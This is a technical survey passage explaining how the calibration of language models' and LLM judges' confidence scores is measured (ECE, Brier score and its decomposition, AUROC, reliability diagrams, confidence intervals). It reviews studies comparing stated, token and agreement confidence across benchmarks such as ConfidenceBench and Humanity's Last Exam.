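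They compared the scores by ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and by AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. These are the averages over the 20 settings:

| Score | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

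After the bare question, the ECEs of stated and token confidence differed by 0.304 on average, regardless of which was better. Switching to the original prompt changed that gap by 0.287, almost as much as the gap itself. For AUROC, the gap was 0.145 and the switch changed it by 0.189. The change was statistically clear in 19 settings for ECE and 17 for AUROC. On each measure, the switch reversed which confidence score was better in eight settings, counting only statistically clear reversals.

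The two ECE averages for token confidence are nearly equal because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. Mean token confidence rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. Confidence was below the model's accuracy in 18 of 20 settings after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. Which context gave better calibration therefore depended on the model's accuracy. The original prompt was better in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 50% and in none where it was below 50%.

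The change in AUROC is harder to explain by a difference in scale, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Token confidence ranked the answers better after the original prompt in all 20 settings. Wagner and Abend are right that token probabilities describe words, but these probabilities can still discriminate well when they are read after the original prompt.

Most of the shift came from the instruction to give only a short guess, not from the request for a probability. That instruction alone removed the average AUROC advantage of stated confidence. A likely reason is that a model often answers a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even when the model can answer correctly.

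That explanation fits another of Kim and Kang's results. When the models chose a letter from four options, the shift in AUROC averaged only 0.043, and which score was better never changed. The ECE shift was also small for four of the five models but reached 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions. A judge that picks a verdict from a fixed list is closer to this case than to the main experiment, so its token confidence may be more stable.

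The rule for marking answers also mattered, because it defines the event whose probability the score estimates. The default rule accepted an answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it. On the 15 settings where the researchers could make the comparison, requiring an exact match changed the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the original prompt.

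Stated confidence had its own weaknesses when the models rated answers that the researchers supplied, which is closer to a judge's job. A correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs it got less. On one set of trivia questions, changing the spelling of a correct answer shifted the score by 0.114, twice the difference between right and wrong answers.

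Kim and Kang recommend reading token confidence, and setting any threshold for it, under the prompt that produced the answer. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, of up to 72 billion parameters. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers, or models that reason before answering.

### Round numbers and the choice of scale

The confidence a model states depends on the scale in the prompt. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions about general knowledge, math and common misconceptions, and had them state their confidence in each answer as a whole number. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its scores. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

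The models' most common scores were also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68% of items and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, which it did on 42% of items, and was right on 85% of those. This clustering makes thresholds coarse, so if a team raises its threshold for automatic approval from 95 to 96, every item scored 95 goes to human review.

The models still favored multiples of five when the scale was unusual. On a scale of 0 to 73, multiples of five made up 71% to 83% of the scores, though they are only about a fifth of the possible values. On a scale of 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave scores well outside the range 21% of the time. On a scale of 60 to 100, the models' scores stayed near the top instead of spreading out. Dai and Wang suggest that models favor numbers that are common in their training text.

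A scale of 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100 for every model, as measured by meta-d′, which psychologists developed for people's confidence ratings. It builds on d′, a measure of how well someone tells two things apart, such as whether a faint tone was present or absent. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains meta-d′ as the d′ that a person with ideal insight would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Someone who guesses at random can't know which guesses were right, so both values should be zero. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ shows how much of the evidence behind a decision also reaches the confidence rating. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% is lost.

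With a seventh model added for this comparison, the average ratio was 0.82 on the 0 to 20 scale, 0.76 on 0 to 100, and 0.70 on 0 to 5. ECE improved as well, from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2.

There is good reason to doubt the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that meta-d′ only makes sense when the task is a choice between two alternatives with a confidence rating. Open-ended questions offer no such choice, so researchers compute both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, and the ratio then doesn't measure insight. Cacioli used the ratio in an earlier version of the paper and dropped it for this reason. The objection seems to apply to Dai and Wang, whose questions were multiple-choice or open-ended math and who also computed d′ from the confidence scores. They report AUROC, which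 would avoid the problem, only for the 0 to 100 scale.

Some of the accuracy figures are also puzzling. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% on the GSM8K math questions, although OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 92% on that test in 2023. Gemini's reported overall accuracy is 78%, but its results on the three sets of questions average less than 76%. A team with labeled items can easily test whether a scale of 0 to 20 improves AUROC for its own judge. The software then has to divide each score by 20, so it records 18 as 0.90.

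## How calibration is measured

Calibration is a property of a group of records. Let p be the confidence score in a record, and let y be 1 if the answer or verdict turned out to be correct and 0 if it didn't. The scores are calibrated if, for every value of p that occurs,

P(y = 1 | p) = p

The left side is the share of correct records among all those with score p. Because a single record's y is either 0 or 1, it has no such share and can refute only a score of exactly 0 or 1. If the Danube verdict at 0.90 proves wrong, the judge may still be perfectly calibrated, since one in ten of its verdicts at 0.90 should be wrong.

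### Three measures on one set of records

Suppose a judge has produced 200 records, and a team has checked every verdict.

| Confidence score | Records | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

To compute ECE, the team sorts the records into bins by score range and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of records in each bin. With one bin for each score, both gaps are 0.10, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

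The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all records. At a score of 0.9, a correct record adds 0.01 and an incorrect one adds 0.81. At 0.6, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The Brier score is therefore:

(80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.16 + 50 × 0.36) / 200 = 43 / 200 = 0.215

To compute AUROC, the team pairs each of the 130 correct records with each of the 70 incorrect ones, which makes 9,100 pairs. The correct record has the higher score in 80 × 50 = 4,000 pairs. The scores tie in 80 × 20 + 50 × 50 = 4,100 pairs, and each tie counts as half a pair. AUROC is (4,000 + 2,050) / 9,100, or about 0.665.

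AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.665 if the judge had written 0.99 instead of 0.9 and 0.98 instead of 0.6. But ECE would rise to 0.335.

Now suppose a second judge gives the same 200 verdicts but always states a confidence of 0.65, which is its overall accuracy.

| Measure | Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 | Always 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0 |
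| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.215 | 0.2275 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.665 | 0.5 |

The second judge is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer decide which verdicts to check. The first judge's scores are ten points too high, but a reviewer who starts with the records at 0.6 will find 50 of the 70 mistakes in the first 100. Anyone can bring ECE to zero by replacing every score with the overall accuracy, which is one reason *JUCAL* (2026) describes ECE as severely limited. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score.

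### What the Brier score combines

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 separates the two. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it in a few lines. In a group of records with score p, of which a share q are correct, the average squared error is:

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero when the group is calibrated. Averaging both terms over all groups and rearranging the second gives:

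Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average of (p − q)². Both gaps in the example are 0.10, so it is 0.01. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Here it is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.65)² + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.65)² = 0.0225.
- Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. It does not depend on the confidence scores.

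The total is 0.01 − 0.0225 + 0.2275 = 0.215. For the judge that always states 0.65, reliability and resolution are both zero. If the team changed the first judge's 0.9 to 0.8 and its 0.6 to 0.5, reliability would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.205, with no change in AUROC.

The uncertainty term is also the Brier score that results from stating the overall accuracy as the confidence score every time. A useful set of scores should have a lower Brier score than this, which requires resolution to be greater than reliability error (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013).

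The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare between models. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 0.95 has no discrimination, yet its Brier score is 0.0475, far better than 0.215. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 15 models by Brier score on 200 multiple-choice questions and treats a lower score as better calibration, but some of the differences must come from accuracy and discrimination. Its baseline of 0.1875 is the uncertainty term for random guessing among four options, 0.25 × 0.75.

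Real scores can show the same conflict between ECE and usefulness as the two judges' scores. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated and agreement confidence for small Qwen2.5 models on the same 842 questions. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement confidence had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). After calibration, the stated scores stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of ten combinations of model and question set, they never exceeded 0.50, so a rule that accepted only answers scored above 0.50 would have accepted none.

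A correction that improves calibration can make the scores worse overall. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in a range with the share correct in that range. An earlier study judged a version of it the best available for image classifiers, based on calibration error alone. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reanalyzed those classifiers' predictions. On one set of images, the method cut average calibration error from 0.063 to 0.009 but raised the Brier score from 0.781 to 1.832 (all multiplied by 100). The share of wrong classifications also rose, from 4.9% to 11.0%. Binning had given the same score to predictions that previously had different ones, so much of the discrimination was lost.

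### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if reporting any other probability gives a higher expected penalty.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Let q be the probability the judge assigns to its verdict being correct, and p the score it reports. Its expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q. If q = 0.8, the expected penalty is 0.16 for a report of 0.8, 0.17 for 0.9, and 0.20 for 1.

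Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, the same judge would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 for reporting 1, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty.

The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. The error rate is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 the forecast falls (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*). For forecasts with two possible outcomes, every strictly proper score splits into reliability and resolution terms, as the Brier score does. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended this result to any finite number of outcomes.

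ECE is not strictly proper. For example, a judge might be able to distinguish verdicts that have a 0.8 chance of being right from equally common ones that have a 0.5 chance. Reporting those probabilities gives an expected gap of zero between confidence and accuracy, but so does reporting 0.65 for every verdict. Selecting or training a judge on ECE alone therefore does not reward it for reporting which verdicts are more likely to be right.

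### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the share correct in each bin against the average confidence score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, overconfident ones below it and underconfident ones above it. The 200 records give two points, at (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.5), both 0.10 below the diagonal. The judge that always states 0.65 gives one point, on the diagonal. A histogram of the scores usually goes below the diagram, because a point based on three records otherwise looks the same as one based on 300.

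The diagram can change a lot with the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different diagrams from the same 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, when they used 9, 10 and 11 bins. They propose a method that chooses the bins based on the data. It starts with a separate group for each score and assumes that accuracy never falls as the score rises. Where accuracy does fall, the method merges the neighboring groups and averages them. If equal numbers of records at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are correct 70%, 60% and 90% of the time, the first two groups merge at 65%. The assumption is usually sensible, but if a judge were less accurate at 0.8 than at 0.7, the merged diagram would not show it.

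Dimitriadis and colleagues add a consistency band, a shaded region around the diagonal, to separate miscalibration from chance. This band is unrelated to the low, medium and high bands in a record. They simulate many sets of outcomes in which every score is perfectly calibrated, draw the curve for each set, and shade the range that holds 90% of the curves at each score. A real curve that leaves this region is evidence of miscalibration.

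### How ECE can mislead

ECE also depends on how the records are binned. Suppose 70 of the 100 records at 0.6 had been correct instead of 50. The judge would be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, and ECE with separate bins would still be 0.10. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, and ECE would be 0. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) explains that, with unlimited data, binning can make ECE lower than the true calibration error but never higher.

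The problem is worse for stated confidence, because models use so few values that most bins are empty or nearly empty. Dai and Wang computed ECE in several ways from the same GPT-5.2 scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was 0.082 with 10 bins of equal width, 0.102 with 20, and 0.051 with 10 bins holding equal numbers of records. Bins with equal numbers of records are awkward here because a very common score such as 95 has to be split between them arbitrarily. If a model uses only about 20 values, a team can give each common value its own bin and report the number of records in it.

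Comparisons of expected calibration error (ECE) are often less sensitive to the choice of binning rule than the ECE values themselves. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tries five binning rules on a model's original scores and two corrected versions. The original scores' ECE ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 depending on the rule, but the three versions ranked in the same order under all five.

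Sampling error usually pushes ECE upward. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero, because every bin will have some gap by chance and ECE counts gaps in either direction as positive. If the judge in the example were perfectly calibrated at 0.9 and 0.6, a sample of 200 records would still give an ECE of about 0.03 on average. Small bins are much noisier. In a bin of ten records with a true accuracy of 70%, the observed accuracy is off by 11 percentage points on average.

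ECE estimated from a limited sample can be too low because binning hides error, or too high because noise adds it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that using more bins does not always help. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) proves, for a squared version of ECE, that the upward bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A more accurate model can therefore look better calibrated on the same questions when it isn't.

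Opposite errors can also cancel between subgroups. Suppose a judge always states 0.8 and is right on 95 of 100 legal answers and 65 of 100 medical ones. Pooled accuracy is 80% and ECE is 0, although each subgroup is off by 15 points. Changing the bins would not reveal this, because all the scores are identical. Evaluators can detect such errors by computing the gap separately for each subgroup and keeping its sign. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this and found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact words of books, but slightly underconfident on questions it had no way to answer, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

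Calibration can vary greatly between tasks. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice and a confidence score instead of free text. Its median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.157, but its ECE was 0.039 for identifying figures of speech and 0.538 for rating empathy in support conversations. On the empathy task, Jev was right on 38% of the items where its confidence was 0.9 or above, compared with 37% of all items.

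### A confidence interval for calibration error

Since some ECE is always due to chance, a team needs to know how much. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, provide an interval for a version of ECE that averages the squared gaps and takes the square root. (An interval around the accuracy of a single group is a simpler problem.)

Their first step removes the upward bias. Let u = y − p be the error in one record. Squaring a bin's average error multiplies each record's u by itself, and these products are never negative, so they inflate the result. The researchers instead multiply only the errors of *different* records, where chance errors cancel on average. For each bin, they add up these products over all ordered pairs and divide by the number of records in the bin minus one. They then add the results for all bins and divide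 by the total number of records.

In the example, the errors at 0.9 sum to −10, and their squares sum to 17. The products of errors from different records therefore sum to (−10)² − 17 = 83. At 0.6, the same calculation gives 100 − 26 = 74. The estimate is (83/99 + 74/99) / 200 = 0.0079, and its square root is 0.089. Without the correction, the square root would be 0.10.

The second step is to calculate an interval for the estimate. The estimate varies less when a model is perfectly calibrated than when it isn't, so one standard formula can't cover both cases. Sun and colleagues adjust the usual interval to exclude negative values, then add zero if the estimate is small enough for a perfectly calibrated model to have produced it by chance.

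In simulations with 100 records, their 90% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that recomputes a figure on random redraws of the same records, contained it far too rarely when the true error was small. The choice of method can change the conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while theirs ran from 0 to 8.3%.

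They also tested the stated confidence of four language models on 100 questions about business ethics. Ordinary ECE with 20 bins was 37.3% for Llama 2 7B, 13.9% for Llama 3 8B, 9.0% for Qwen3 8B and 7.2% for Qwen3 14B. Only Llama 2 was significantly miscalibrated, as 100 questions were too few to distinguish even Llama 3's 13.9% from chance.

That result does not show that the other three models are calibrated, since a test this small would miss a moderate error. The mathematical guarantee also holds only if scores spread over the whole possible range, which stated confidence rarely does, and if the model has not trained on the test questions. When the researchers mixed training images into an image classifier's test set, its measured calibration error fell toward zero.

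### Graded answers and faulty labels

All these measures need y to be 0 or 1. If correctness is graded on a scale, a cutoff such as "at least 4 out of 5" can convert each grade to one of those values. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that reducing a free-form answer to correct or incorrect loses important detail. Another option is to keep partial credit, with y = 0.5 for a half-right answer. The squared error is then lowest when p equals the expected credit, so p is no longer a probability, and accuracy times error rate no longer gives the uncertainty term.

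A third option is to keep all the grades and have the judge give a probability for each. The Brier score is then the sum of the squared errors across the grades. If a judge gives "correct" 0.7, "partially correct" 0.2 and "incorrect" 0.1, and the answer is partially correct, the score is 0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.14. With two grades, this score is twice the single-probability Brier score, so scores from papers that use different versions are not comparable.

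The two versions of the Brier score can appear in the same table. On the empathy task, Ibrahim and Zaki list a Brier score of 1.160 for Jev and 0.518 for Claude Opus 5, although the two had similar accuracy and ECE. The single-probability version cannot exceed 1, so Jev's score must use the other version, whereas Opus 5 stated only one probability per item. Most of the apparent difference therefore probably comes from the different formulas.

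Errors in the reference labels can make a calibrated judge look overconfident, as in the earlier example of the judge and the annotator. These errors may all be of the same kind. In a study by Ghosh and colleagues, people rechecked 200 automatic grades and found five errors. In all five, the same grader had rejected a correct math answer because of its formatting. That grader was wrong on 10% of its answers that were rechecked.

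If a team knows how often its grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the accuracy in each bin:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − b) / (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and b is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. Suppose 90 of 100 answers given at 0.9 confidence are correct, but the grader rejects one correct answer in ten and makes no other mistakes. The team counts 81 correct answers, and the formula recovers the true accuracy: (0.81 − 0) / (1 − 0.10 − 0) = 0.90. The correction works only if a and b are the same at every confidence level, so the hand-checked sample should include answers with both high and low confidence scores.

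An easier check is to recompute ECE on the items where a second, independent model agrees with the label. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* does this for labels that a language model wrote. The second model agreed on 1,028 of 1,065 items, and ECE on those was 0.138, compared with 0.143 on all items. Scattered label errors therefore probably don't explain the result, but the check can't rule out mistakes that both models share.

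Confidence scores may not reflect disagreement among annotators either. One of Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks, rating the politeness of requests, included separate scores from five people. None of the six models tested was noticeably less confident on the requests the annotators disagreed about. Two of them, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, were slightly more confident on those requests.

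## How well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

A language model's stated confidence in its own answers is usually too high, but the error ranges from about 2 percentage points to more than 80. Much of that range comes from the difficulty of the questions. A model's accuracy can fall by about 60 points between an easy test and a very hard one, while its average confidence falls by only 11.

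### Early results

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state how often it got each type of addition or subtraction question right. The skill carried over only partly to new types of question. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the model's Brier score was 0.220, better than the 0.341 for a fixed probability chosen from the training questions. On multiplication and division, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.155 for the model and 0.153 for the fixed probability.

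Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied token confidence instead. They showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true". Their largest model was fairly well calibrated after it had seen examples of the task. Without examples, its probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%.

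Two 2023 studies that asked chat models to state their confidence as a number got different results. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 on trivia questions, 0.201 on science questions and 0.350 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On all three sets, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reported that GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.180 over eight sets of questions and an AUROC of 0.627, not far above chance. In their tests of GPT-3.5, agreement among five answers had a higher average AUROC than stated confidence (0.730 against 0.564).

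The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement over agreement confidence. Xiong and colleagues found the largest gain on GSM8K, the set of school math problems, where AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927. Arithmetic slips tend to vary between attempts, whereas a model that has learned a false fact will often repeat it. Xiong and colleagues also found a case of low ECE without any discrimination. When GPT-4 reasoned before answering GSM8K questions, it gave every answer 100% confidence and was right 93.6% of the time, for an ECE of 0.064.

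### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues designed ConfidenceBench (2026) to provoke several kinds of misplaced confidence. One of them wrote all 200 multiple-choice questions by hand, and the team keeps them private so that models cannot train on them. There are 50 of each type:

- Spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
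- Calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookups, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable questions, about facts that nobody could work out without having been there.

The prompt specifies a JSON object with an `answer` and a `probability` from 0 to 100, and defines 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and exactly one minute per question.

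The last column below is the uncertainty term, the Brier score each would get by always stating its own overall accuracy.

| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Always stating overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
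| GPT-5, high effort | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
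| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. That figure is the uncertainty term for an accuracy of 25%, so it is the wrong baseline for a model like Claude Opus 4.1, which was right two-thirds of the time. Compared with the uncertainty term for its own accuracy, given in the last column, Opus 4.1's confidence scores were useful. By the same comparison, those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 added nothing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's made its score much worse.

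Ranking by the same column changes the order at the top. The volunteer's confidence scores halved the Brier score compared with always stating 70.5%. The reduction was 44% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini's joint first place is largely due to its accuracy. A single volunteer can't represent people in general, and with 200 questions, small gaps in the table mean little.

Nearly all the models answered calculations accurately and with suitable confidence, though Flash-Lite was again the exception. The volunteer scored 88% on calculations, 92% on spatial puzzles, 56% on word lookups and 28% on unknowable questions. Word lookups produced most of the refusals, often because a model declined to quote a copyrighted book. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count each refusal as a random guess with a confidence of 25, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse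 the hardest questions look better than they are.

On unknowable questions, the strong models were underconfident. They usually stated a confidence of 25, which the prompt suggests for a guess, but were right far more than 25% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall accuracy implies that it got at least 31% of these questions right, even if it answered all the others correctly. The paper does not explain how models beat chance. Perhaps some options are more common in the world than others, and models favor those options without raising their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types.

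### Numbers, wording and token probabilities in 80 models

A model can also express doubt through its wording, with phrases like "probably" or "I think". In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared this wording with stated and token confidence in 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. They used a single prompt to elicit a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedged language where the model was unsure. Llama 4 Maverick then rated how confident each response sounded with the number removed. Token confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response.

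Wording did best on average, by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC. The average hides a split between weak and strong models, as these results from May 2025 show:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE: number / tokens / wording | AUROC: number / tokens / wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 / 0.579 / 0.356 | 0.526 / 0.570 / 0.763 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 / 0.074 / 0.166 | 0.748 / 0.684 / 0.748 |
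| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.081 / 0.164 / 0.097 | 0.790 / 0.703 / 0.774 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.6% | 0.055 / not available / 0.094 | 0.776 / not available / 0.741 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 88.0% | 0.025 / 0.048 / 0.015 | 0.778 / 0.761 / 0.762 |

For Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1, the plain number beat the wording on both measures. The wording did far better for the smallest models because, as Tao and colleagues noticed, small models often ignore the instructions. Llama 4 Maverick gives such responses low ratings, and many of them are wrong. To that extent, the rating reflects a failure to follow instructions rather than the model's own doubt. For a developer using a strong model, the study gives no clear reason to replace a numeric field with a second model that reads the tone.

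Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of responses because they could not extract an answer or a score. Some of these came from reasoning models that ran out of tokens before answering, probably on hard questions. The paper's text gives the accuracy of the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B as 67%, but its results table gives 88%. If the lower figure counts dropped responses as wrong, the model failed to finish about a quarter of the questions, and its excellent ECE covers only the rest.

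In a smaller comparison on the Qwen3 family, the researchers also sampled ten more answers to each question. For Qwen3 32B, using agreement with those answers as the confidence measure gave an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.228 and 0.689 for the model's stated confidence. This supports Xiong and colleagues' view of resampling, though it takes about ten times as much computation.

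### Humanity's Last Exam and the effect of difficulty

When Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, launched in January 2025, Phan and colleagues found high calibration error in every model they tested on it. In April 2025, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, by Han, Lee and colleagues, reported significantly lower calibration errors for those two reasoning models than for earlier ones. In September 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reported that most models still had calibration errors above 70%.

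These percentages are not ECE. The benchmark uses root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, for which *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer science proofs, gives the formula:

RMS error = √( Σ (records in bin / all records) × (accuracy − average confidence)² )

RMS error squares the gaps, so large gaps count more than they do in ECE. If two equal bins have gaps of 0 and 20 points, ECE is 10 points and RMS error is about 14. With the same bins, RMS error is never lower than ECE. The benchmark also counts a missing confidence score as 100, which can raise its figures further.

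Faulty questions have inflated measured calibration errors. *HLE-Verified* (February 2026), a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, retested Gemini 3 Pro. On the revised questions, the model's accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. Some of its apparent overconfidence had therefore come from defects in the questions or the answer key. On the full set, the error fell only from 56% to 49%, so most of it did not come from these defects.

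Wang and colleagues provide the clearest view of difficulty, because they gave the same ten models three tests and used ordinary ECE throughout. Between GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam they placed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are six of the models, as of January 2026:

| Model | ECE, GSM8K | ECE, GPQA Diamond | ECE, Humanity's Last Exam | Average confidence, first and last test |
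|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.020 | 0.058 | 0.506 | 99% and 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.021 | 0.087 | 0.567 | 98% and 69% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.473 | 81% and 51% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.036 | 0.144 | 0.740 | 99% and 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 0.019 | 0.096 | 0.494 | 98% and 77% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.149 | 0.536 | 0.846 | 100% and 88% |

Every model lowered its confidence on the hardest test, but none lowered it nearly enough. GPT-5 Nano's stated confidence was lower than the other models' on every test, so it had the lowest ECE of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam but the highest on GSM8K, where it was right about 97% of the time with a stated confidence of 81%. A team that chose a model by its calibration on one of these tests could easily choose the wrong one for the other.

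A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give unreliable answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that invented every answer and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

### Whether reasoning improves calibration

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, which isolates the effect of reasoning because the underlying model stays the same. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then stood at 0.121 at high effort. The last difference is smaller than the variation between runs. More reasoning helped up to a point, and after that the test could not detect any further gain.

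They also conclude that larger models are better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. Claude and Gemini fit that pattern. The GPT-5 models fit it only when compared at the same reasoning effort, since GPT-5 set to low effort is less well calibrated than the much smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano.

Reasoning improves calibration partly by raising accuracy. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 14 points and the ECE of its stated confidence fell by 13, so the ECE could have improved without any drop in confidence. The rise in its AUROC from 0.689 to 0.733 is better evidence that its confidence had become more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. For DeepSeek V3.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, reasoning lowered average confidence by about 8 points and raised accuracy by roughly 16. Lower confidence therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement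 in ECE, assuming the model was overconfident at nearly every confidence level.

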